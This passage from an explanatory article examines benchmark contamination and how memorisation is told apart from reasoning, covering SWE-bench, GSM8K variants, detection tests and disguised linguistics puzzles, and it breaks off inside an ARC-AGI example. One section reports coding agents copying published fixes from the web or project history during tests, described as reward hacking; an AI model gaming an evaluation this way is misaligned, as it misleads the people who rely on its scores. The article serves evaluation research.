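The MBPP figure is less alarming than it looks, because the exercises are so elementary that any large collection of Python code would contain them, even if nobody had ever published MBPP. The judging model could also count a text as a duplicate when one problem merely contained the other. The CodeForces figure is more surprising, though it falls to 28.4% if only the single closest match counts. The true numbers are probably higher, since the search covered so little of the pretraining text.

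The copies of ZebraLogic were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's training, although its developers also use ZebraLogic to evaluate the model. They reported scores of 18% after the first stage of post-training, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the last. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates in the second stage's data, so they attributed the first increase to better reasoning and the second largely to training on the test. If they are right, about two thirds of the total improvement came from better reasoning.

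#### What training on duplicates does

To test whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in two, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of one half with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, or the range of percentages where the researchers tried several ways of rewording the items.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen half | Exact copies: unseen half | Reworded copies: seen half | Reworded copies: unseen half |
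|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

Training on reworded copies of MuSR problems helped the model as much as training on exact copies, and it improved as much on MuSR mysteries it had not seen as on those it had. Training on texts that merely resembled MuSR made hardly any difference. The improvement from training on copies did not carry over to True Detective, another set of mystery stories, where the model stayed close to its original 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. The model got better at MuSR's particular kind of problem, but not noticeably better at solving mysteries in general.

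The other benchmarks fit this account less well. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles did not help, and one way of rewording them made the model much worse. Training on reworded MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, a different benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have learned something more general about programming. The solutions also came from a much stronger model than Olmo 3, and on MuSR a better teacher produced a larger gain. Some of what looks like contamination may therefore be ordinary learning from good examples.

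A further experiment used less contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training items duplicate any given MBPP exercise, so they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 10,000 items that included four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. The model scored 66.4% on those mysteries and 54.4% on the other 125, compared with 50.0% on the whole set for a model trained only on clean data. With Qwen3, another open model, the contaminated version scored 65.6% on the half it had seen and 52.0% on the other, while the clean version scored 53.6% on the whole set. Reworded copies clearly helped with the items they duplicated, but the evidence of a gain on the rest is weak, since 4.4 points on 125 mysteries is only five or six answers. The rate of duplication is also high for MuSR, because it was estimated from very common programming exercises, whereas the search had found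 no duplicates of MuSR.

### Practice on the format and type of question

A company can prepare a model for a test without having any of the test items, by training it on other questions with the same layout, much as students work through practice papers. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test in training. They don't consider it cheating, but they think it makes comparisons between models misleading.

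They compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, because around that time developers began to report practices such as adding questions and answers to pretraining text. Bigger training runs give higher scores, so a fair comparison has to allow for the amount of computation. They fitted this equation:

*A* = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r* + error

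*A* is the model's accuracy, *C* is the computation used in pretraining, *c* is the point where models begin to do better than guessing, *r* is the score from guessing, and *α* is how fast accuracy rises after that point. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at the same amount of computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the newer models led by about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant, and some older models had risen from chance level to well above it. This suggests that the newer models had already received much of this training during pretraining.

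#### The same questions in two formats

Leaked test items could also have given the newer models their lead. To separate the two explanations, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used HellaSwag and the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Each question in both benchmarks has four possible answers. Evaluators normally score them by the "cloze" method, in which the model isn't shown a list of options and its answer is whichever of the four it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. MMLU instead lists the options and asks the model to pick one. Small models can be bad at this for reasons that have little to do with knowledge, such as a strong tendency to choose A.

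Under cloze scoring, the newer models had no significant lead on ARC or HellaSwag. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag, but these leads disappeared once older and newer models had equal practice with multiple-choice questions. The newer models' lead on MMLU also disappeared under cloze scoring. The researchers conclude that the newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily know more or remember particular test items.

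Leakage would not explain why older models caught up after practising on different questions, even if a model can recall a stored item only in the format in which it stored it. The argument is convincing for MMLU. It is less clear for GSM8K, because 600,000 mathematics problems teach mathematics as well as a format, so the lead that disappeared may have been a real difference in skill. The study also does not rule out leakage in particular models, such as ERNIE, whose recited answers have nothing to do with format.

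#### Synthetic practice

Developers can also have a model write thousands of new practice problems in the style of a benchmark, as some have done with ARC-AGI puzzles. Qin and colleagues treat this as a form of benchmaxxing, which means optimising for a benchmark without training on its test items. A model prepared this way may do badly on altered versions of familiar tasks. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo built MaxxBench to test this by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks. When Qin and colleagues ran it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. This is only suggestive evidence of overpreparation, because the altered tasks may be harder and both models still solved most of them.

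Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might try to cover every common task in training, and a model trained that way could be very useful. But its scores would be poor evidence of the adaptability Chollet wants to measure.

### SWE-bench Verified

Several of these routes can affect SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of its problems and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly graded. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard measure of programming ability. Each problem gives the model a report of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from before the fix. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests, some of which check that the problem is gone and others that the rest of the program still works.

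All the problems come from public projects, so the reports and the programmers' fixes were on the web long before most current models were trained. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude only the text of each report, without any code or file names, and asked which files needed changing. Claude 3.5 named every file in the real fix for 65% of the problems, compared with 12% on BeetleBox, a similar collection from other popular Python projects.

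That gap probably exaggerates the effect of memory, because fixes in SWE-bench Verified seem to involve fewer files than those in BeetleBox, which makes it easier to name them all. When the model had to name only one correct file, its score rose modestly to 73% on SWE-bench Verified but jumped to 43% on BeetleBox. The remaining gap is still large. Some of it may come from general familiarity with SWE-bench Verified's 12 projects, but BeetleBox also includes famous projects, such as Ansible and Apache Airflow.

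More direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they remembered of each problem. Given little more than a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the report and the exact replacement code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Every model could do something similar for at least some problems. OpenAI doesn't report for how many, so these results prove that the models had been exposed to benchmark problems, but not how much that raised their scores.

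The audit also found that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the report didn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features not requested in the report.

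These faults make contamination more helpful to a model. A programmer can't deduce an arbitrary name from a report that leaves it out, but a model that remembers the original fix can supply it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered roughly when that setting was added to the software. Passing such problems is better evidence of memory than of skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

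An earlier review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, described the error rate as relatively low, and the organisation put it at 5–10%. OpenAI's 59.4% covers only problems that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set if all the others are sound, which is still more than Epoch AI estimated. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels it "Flawed", but the organisation continues to publish results, using 484 of the 500 problems.

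OpenAI first suggested SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement. OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. By then, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

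### Answers looked up during the test

A model may also find the answer during the test, which forgetting and filtering can't prevent. Many models now act as agents that can run commands, open files and often search the web. On a benchmark made from old software problems, an agent may find the published fix online. It may also find the fix in the project's history, the record of changes that programmers normally store with the code, because some test set-ups included changes made after the problem was reported. This can happen even if the model never saw the problem before the test.

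In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured this practice for Cursor, which sells a coding assistant and its own model. An automated auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. Jain then removed the repositories' later history and blocked web access except for downloads of standard software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

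If 63% of the successes came from lookups, Opus 4.8 looked up the answers to about 55% of all the tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer look them up, so it could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks by itself. This estimate is rough, because the auditor may have made mistakes and blocking the web may also have removed legitimate help.

The effect can still distort comparisons between models, because newer ones are better at finding answers. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8's lead over the older Opus 4.6 fell from 15 points with the usual access to 6 without it. The same restrictions lowered the scores of OpenAI's models by less, generally between 1 and 4 points.

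Some evaluators now block these routes. Epoch AI allows no network access and deletes all later history, and the maintainers of SWE-bench have removed future changes from their set-up. The company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after it found models copying solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Blocking access makes a test less like real work, since programmers use the web all the time. Jain prefers tests built from private code, partly because no agent can look up a fix that nobody has published.

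## How recall is told apart from reasoning

A private test protects future scores from leaks, but it doesn't show how a model got its score on a test that is already public. Outsiders usually have only the model to examine. Some look for traces of the test in the model's output, or in the probabilities it gives to pieces of text. Others change the questions and see whether the score falls. Neither method is conclusive, because a model may have seen a question and still work out the answer, and a score may fall because the new questions are harder.

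### Finishing a truncated question

A model that can finish a question from its opening alone was probably trained on it. One problem in MATH-500, a popular set of mathematics problems, asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave two open models the first 40% of this question. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors.

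Wu and colleagues repeated the exercise on several sets of problems, using a version of Qwen that specialises in mathematics. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model, after seeing the first 60% or 80% of the text, reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Questions | Qwen, from 60% | Qwen, from 80% | Llama, from 60% | Llama, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 65.8 | 3.8 | 17.8 |
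| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 55.4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 56.7 | 0 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 10.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

AMC and AIME are American school competitions. The 2025 AIME and this version of LiveMathBench came out after Qwen2.5, so the model can't have trained on them. When given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, it still completed five, presumably because the endings of some problems are easy to guess. A single completed question is weak evidence of memorisation, and researchers need a comparison model or a newer test to show how often guessing succeeds. Guessing explains very little of Qwen's result on MATH-500.

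The answers are even stronger evidence of memorisation. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen answered 53.6% correctly and Llama 2.4%. Mathematical ability helps little when the last 40% of a problem is missing. On LiveMathBench, the two models scored 2% and 1%. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in the later Qwen3 models. They also report that Qwen2.5 does well on the newer tests when given the full questions, so it can evidently solve problems as well as recall them.

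Memorisation may also explain a puzzling result about reinforcement learning. Several groups had reported that Qwen's MATH-500 score rose even when they gave rewards at random, while Llama gained little or nothing. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they shouldn't teach a model to reason. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training instead made Qwen more likely to produce answers it had already memorised, and helped it adapt to the format of the prompts. To test this, they wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily and random ones produced no reliable improvement. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because long calculations with decimal answers differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new.

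### Dates and marker strings

The two AIME papers also illustrate a simpler method, which is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A model that relies on recall should do worse on the later questions. But competitions vary in difficulty from year to year, and many of them are short. If a model solves half of 30 problems, its score has a standard error of about 9 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 13 points, so a gap of less than 25 points or so could easily be chance. Larger collections of dated questions reduce this noise, but they don't remove differences in difficulty. A model may also be able to answer a later question without much new reasoning if the question closely resembles an earlier one.

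Benchmark designers can add a marker, often called a canary string, to every file of the benchmark. It is a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. If they don't, the model may learn the string, and anyone can test for this by asking the model to produce it. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model is extremely unlikely to produce it by guessing.

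Even so, a model that can produce the string may not have seen the questions, because it could have learned the string from a discussion of the benchmark that quoted none of them. A model that can't produce the string may still have seen the questions, because people often copy them to other websites without it.

### The order of the questions

A statistical test can detect memorisation that doesn't show in a model's output. The order of the questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. A model that trained on the file may do so. ERNIE's recital of three consecutive MMLU questions is an extreme case. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a test with a known false positive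 rate.

In the basic version, the tester joins all the questions into one long text and records the probability that the model gives to it. The tester then does the same for *m* random shuffles of the questions, and counts the number *k* of shuffles that the model finds more probable than the published order. The *p*-value is:

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

Suppose the tester tries 99 shuffles and the model assigns a higher probability to two of them than to the published order. Then *p* is 3/100, or 0.03, so a model that had not been trained on the file would produce a result this extreme only 3% of the time. With 99 shuffles, this version of the test can never give a *p*-value below 0.01, and testing millions of shuffles would take far too much computation.

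Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into parts. For each part they take the logarithm of the probability of the published order and subtract the average for the shuffled orders. With no contamination, these differences should average zero. If a file has *r* parts, the usual statistic for checking this is:

*t* = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √*r*)

With four parts and differences of 3, 1, 2 and 2, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so *t* is 2 / (0.82 / 2), or about 4.9. The *p*-value is 0.008. A real test uses more parts, and consistent differences across 50 of them can produce extremely small *p*-values.

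Oren and colleagues tested the method's sensitivity by training a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets. The method missed all three sets that appeared once, with *p*-values between 0.16 and 0.48, but detected every set that appeared ten or more times, with *p*-values below one in ten billion. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. They found little sign of widespread copying when they applied the method to several public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral-7B.

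The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. MMLU consists of 57 files, and in 14 of them the test flagged models that couldn't have seen MMLU or were known not to have trained on it. Those files presumably have some natural order, such as related questions next to each other. The test also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to a text supplied by the tester, and companies often don't reveal them. Above all, it detects only copies that keep the published order. A model could train on every question, reworded, translated or in a different order, and still pass.

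### Why detectors fail on reasoning models

Most other detectors examine the probability a model assigns to each token in a text, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on. The Loss test averages the logarithms of these probabilities. Min-K% averages over only the least probable tokens, on the theory that unfamiliar text contains more improbable tokens, while Max-K% uses the most probable ones. LiRA compares the probabilities with those from a second model, to allow for text that is easy for any model to predict.

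Memorisation is harder to detect in reasoning models because developers train them on long worked solutions that they rarely publish. A tester who has only the questions and final answers must run the detector on solutions that the model writes itself. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (October 2025) tests ten detectors in this situation. The researchers trained models on half of the questions in each of six benchmarks, then checked whether the detectors could distinguish that half from the other. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random question from the seen half higher than a random question from the unseen half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

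In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was contaminated during fine-tuning, when it learned from worked solutions, and then trained with reinforcement learning on clean problems. The table shows the average AUROC of the four best detectors.

| Detector | After contaminated fine-tuning | After clean reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| Loss | 75.5% | 61.3% |
| Min-K% | 75.0% | 61.3% |
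| Max-K% | 69.8% | 52.4% |

Five of the other detectors scored below 56% even before the reinforcement learning. By 156 steps of this training, the Loss, Min-K% and Max-K% tests had fallen to nearly 50%. Developers of advanced reasoning models often train them for much longer.

The model had not forgotten the questions, since it averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks after reinforcement learning, compared with 40.5% for a model trained on clean data at both stages. The researchers trace the loss of evidence to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much one update can change the model. When they removed clipping, the Loss test's AUROC fell by 2 points instead of 14. In their analysis, clipping mostly affects unusual solutions, which are more common on questions the model hasn't seen. Training therefore makes the model's typical solutions to unseen questions more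 probable, until they look much like its solutions to seen ones. Developers normally use clipping to keep training stable, so they could hide contamination unintentionally.

The detectors did even worse in the second experiment, where the researchers contaminated four finished reasoning models as the last step. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved from 48.4% to 60.1% on the benchmarks, for example. Yet LiRA's average AUROC was only 52% to 66%, depending on the model, and most other detectors were close to guessing. Training on half the questions had made the models more confident about the other half too. Similarly, when Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on murder mysteries, it improved just as much on mysteries it had not seen. If contamination teaches a model how to answer a whole type of question, a detector that looks for differences between individual questions will find none.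 The experiments used fairly small models, but they are a good reason not to treat a detector's clean result as proof that a reasoning model is uncontaminated.

### A fresh copy of GSM8K

Instead of searching for traces, testers can write new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) presented GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. People wrote all the problems without help from language models, and the researchers kept the set private.

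A fresh copy of a benchmark is useful only if it is as hard as the original, so Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 of the new ones. Two language models from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

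The process also shows how easily new questions can go wrong. The writers produced 2,108 problems, and a second person solved each one without seeing the intended answer. Problems on which the two answers disagreed were discarded, leaving 1,419. Some of the discarded problems were probably fine and the second solver made a mistake, but a less careful team might have published hundreds of faulty ones. These would have lowered every model's score, whether or not it had memorised GSM8K.

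The models with the largest drops scored about 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36, which suggests that memorisation was only part of the cause. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved over half of the new problems.

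Oren and colleagues' order test found no sign of GSM8K in Mistral-7B's training data (*p* = 0.51). This result is consistent with the pattern in the Mistral family, because training on reworded copies or on many similar problems would raise a GSM8K score without teaching the model the order of the problems in the file.

A model whose score doesn't drop on new problems may still have seen the original test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, but Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company had protected only its largest model from contamination. They suggest that Mistral Large was good enough at arithmetic to solve the new problems even if GSM8K had been in its training data.

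### New numbers and irrelevant details

Writing good problems by hand is slow, so Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple automated the job in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. They made some versions harder by adding two more conditions, and others misleading by adding a statement irrelevant to the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

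| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as a sign that models imitate solutions from their training data rather than reason logically, and that some had been trained on GSM8K. The claim drew much criticism, and the evidence for it varies from column to column.

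#### Are the drops real?

Phi-3.5-mini's score fell by 5.9 points when the names and numbers changed. Its scores on the 50 new sets had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original problems as a fixed number and tested whether the average of the 50 sets differed from it. The standard error of that average is 3.4 / √50, or about 0.5 points, so a gap of 5.9 points looks very large by comparison.

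According to Mirzadeh and colleagues' own account of the dispute, Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov objected in 2025 that this is the wrong test, because the original problems are a sample too. The objection is strong. If the original set is just another set of the same kind, it should be compared with the spread of individual sets, not with the precision of their average. It lies about 1.7 standard deviations (5.9 / 3.4) above the average, and roughly one ordinary set in 25 would be as high.

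Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem will solve every version of it, so it makes no sense to model the answers as tosses of a biased coin. They show that Gemma2-9B sometimes solves a problem but fails a version in which only the names differ. This is a fair criticism of the model's reliability, but it is weaker evidence of recall, because a solver who understands the method but occasionally slips would also be inconsistent.

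A better argument for contamination is that 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than on the typical new set. By chance, each model would do so about half the time. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have easier numbers, most models would score higher on them even without contamination.

#### Are the new problems harder?

The new versions have somewhat larger numbers, with more three-digit answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma2-9B-it's solutions were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions, and they conclude that arithmetic can't explain the drop. But the difference adds up over several steps. If a problem takes four equations and one mistake spoils the answer, those rates would give 95.7% and 93.4% correct answers, a difference of 2.3 points. By this rough calculation, arithmetic would account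 for more than a quarter of the model's 7.9-point drop.

Adding two conditions makes a problem harder, so the large drops in that column are weak evidence about memory. The problems with irrelevant statements are more interesting. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and a Llama model both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra statement generally didn't help.

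These models may have learned from thousands of school problems that every number matters. That would be a learned shortcut, not recall of a particular test item, and children used to such problems might make the same mistake. The statement about small kiwis tests whether a solver can ignore a distraction, which is worth testing for its own sake.

Most of these results are now about old models. New names and numbers barely lowered GPT-4o's score in 2024, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, handled the extra conditions. More recent evidence comes from harder tasks, such as MaxxBench's altered software problems, on which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro both scored lower than on the originals.

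### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

A bigger change keeps the type of task but alters its rules, so that a remembered answer is wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) does this in eleven "counterfactual" tasks. One is addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 14 + 27 is 42 instead of 41. In others, Python lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0, or the knights and bishops in chess swap starting places. GPT-4 and other models of the time generally did better than chance under the new rules, but clearly worse than under the usual ones. The researchers also checked that models had understood the change by asking simple questions, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (20).

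The results suggest that the models' skills were partly tied to the usual conditions, but they don't show that the models were reciting stored answers. A person who fully understands how to carry digits will still be slower and less accurate in base 9 than in base 10, because almost everyone has had far more practice in base 10. The researchers acknowledged that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules, at least without extra time. A drop could therefore occur in a model that has only memorised common cases, or in one that applies a general method but has had less practice using it under unfamiliar rules.

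In 2024, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied to critics who had found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did badly on analogies between strings of letters when the alphabet was scrambled. They argued that a scrambled alphabet forces a solver to count positions in a list, which language models were bad at. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it did about as well as people. If they are right, the altered task had added a second difficulty that had little to do with analogy. The altered arithmetic in O'Brien and colleagues' *MatheMagic* raises the same question of whether a new rule is harder to use as well as less familiar.

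### Language puzzles in disguise

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent attempt to stop memory from helping without changing the reasoning. It uses puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Each puzzle gives some words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations. The task is inductive because the solver has to work out the language's rules from these examples and then translate something new. The puzzles are meant for people who have never met the language, but a language model may already know it. *LingOly-TOO* therefore rewrites 82 puzzles in disguised spelling, with up to six versions of each.

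The disguise swaps letters according to rules that experts wrote separately for every puzzle. Random swaps could destroy the pattern that the solver is supposed to find. In Turkish, for example, an ending that means "without" changes to match the last vowel before it:

| Ending | Vowels it follows |
|---|---|
| -sız | a, ı |
| -siz | e, i |
| -suz | o, u |
| -süz | ö, ü |

So *ev* (house) gives *evsiz*, and *tuz* (salt) gives *tuzsuz*. If you swap *e* with *o* and *i* with *u*, *evsiz* and *tuzsuz* become *ovsuz* and *tizsiz*. The words are no longer Turkish, but the vowels still match in the same way, and a solver can find the rule by the same steps. If you swapped only *e* and *o*, the words would be *ovsiz* and *tuzsuz*, and the vowels in *ovsiz* would no longer match. Khouja and colleagues also removed the names of languages and places, but kept personal names and any words borrowed from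 English that might help a solver.

The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles and 0.48 on the disguised ones, where 1 means every answer is exactly right. GPT-5 scored highest on the disguised puzzles, with 0.81 on the easiest level and 0.31 on the hardest.

Khouja and colleagues also calculated a stricter score that counts only a model's worst result among the versions of each question. GPT-5's score then falls to 0.29, which they take as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But the stricter score exaggerates brittleness, because a solver who gets each of six versions right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get all six right only 53% of the time.

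#### What the models were remembering

Several results suggest that knowing the original languages helped the models. The drops were especially large for well-known languages: around 0.59 for the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and 0.57 for the Italian one, averaged over the disguised versions. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original answers right, but only 2% of the disguised ones. It could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any examples, because it knew Welsh.

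To separate knowledge of a language from memory of the puzzles themselves, Khouja and colleagues obtained five puzzles from the 2025 competition before they were online. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in reasoning mode, fell from 0.25 on the originals to 0.20 on the disguised versions, and GPT-4o fell from 0.16 to 0.09. No model could have memorised those puzzles, so something else caused the drop. Five puzzles are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that the models were mainly using their knowledge of the languages, which would give them an unfair advantage even on puzzles they hadn't seen.

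#### Whether the disguise makes the puzzles harder

Strange spelling could also make the puzzles harder by itself. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the disguised puzzles and agreed that the same steps still solved them. One thought they were slightly harder because they looked less familiar, and the other saw no difference.

Another worry was that the disguised words might be split into unhelpful tokens. Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, by making it read each letter separately. Its score fell from 0.087 to 0.053 on the original puzzles and from 0.050 to 0.035 on the disguised ones. Reading letter by letter didn't improve performance on the disguised puzzles, but the test isn't very informative because the model got so few answers right either way.

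The most useful check was a randomised trial in which 172 people each attempted one of six fairly easy puzzles, in either its original or its disguised form. The participants were unlikely to know the languages, which included Warlpiri and Kabyle. They averaged 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the disguised puzzles. This 5.7-point difference is borderline significant, with a *p*-value of 0.04 or 0.06 depending on the method. People also seem to have spent less time on the disguised puzzles, so they may have found them off-putting and given up sooner.

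A fair estimate of what models gain from knowing the languages requires subtracting the human drop from the models' drop. The best models lost about 11 points on the whole benchmark, which leaves roughly 5 after subtracting the 5.7 points that people lost. But people started from a much lower score and lost about a quarter of it. The same proportional loss would take a model from 0.59 to 0.44, lower than the 0.48 that the best models achieved. By that calculation, the disguise alone could explain the models' entire drop.

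Neither calculation is reliable. The trial used only easy puzzles, and about half the participants did no better than random guessing, so it is a poor measure of how much difficulty the disguise adds. On the same six puzzles, Khouja and colleagues report that models' scores dropped by an average of 8.6 points in one analysis and 12.8 in another, both more than the human drop, but the reasoning models lost only about 5.8 points, much the same as people. There is therefore fairly good evidence that knowing the languages helps models in general, and it is strongest for well-known languages. It is much less clear how far the best reasoning models depend on that knowledge.

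## Grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

A linguistics puzzle has to use a real language, which a model may already know. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to avoid this problem. Each puzzle is invented from scratch and uses coloured grids that have no meaning outside the puzzle. Chollet released the first version, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. For about five years, AI systems did badly on puzzles that most people found easy. By late 2026, the best systems were solving more than nine in ten ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

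### The format

In the format that *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes, each puzzle, or task, has at least two demonstration pairs, typically three. Each pair consists of an input grid and the output grid that the task's hidden rule produces from it. The task also has one or more test inputs, and the solver gets two attempts to produce the matching output for each.

A grid can be any size up to 30 rows by 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values. People see the values as colours, while language models usually receive them as digits from 0 to 9. The solver must work out the size of the output grid as well as its contents.

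An attempt counts only if every cell is right. Guessing is useless because there are a billion ways to fill even a three-by-three grid. Even a solver that got each cell right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 20-by-20 grid correctly less than 2% of the time.

### A worked example

In the small puzzle below, which is much easier than most real ones, 0 is the background and the other digits are colours.

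| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0 2 0<br>0 0 0<br>0 0 0 | 0 0 0<br>0 0 0<br>0 2 0 |
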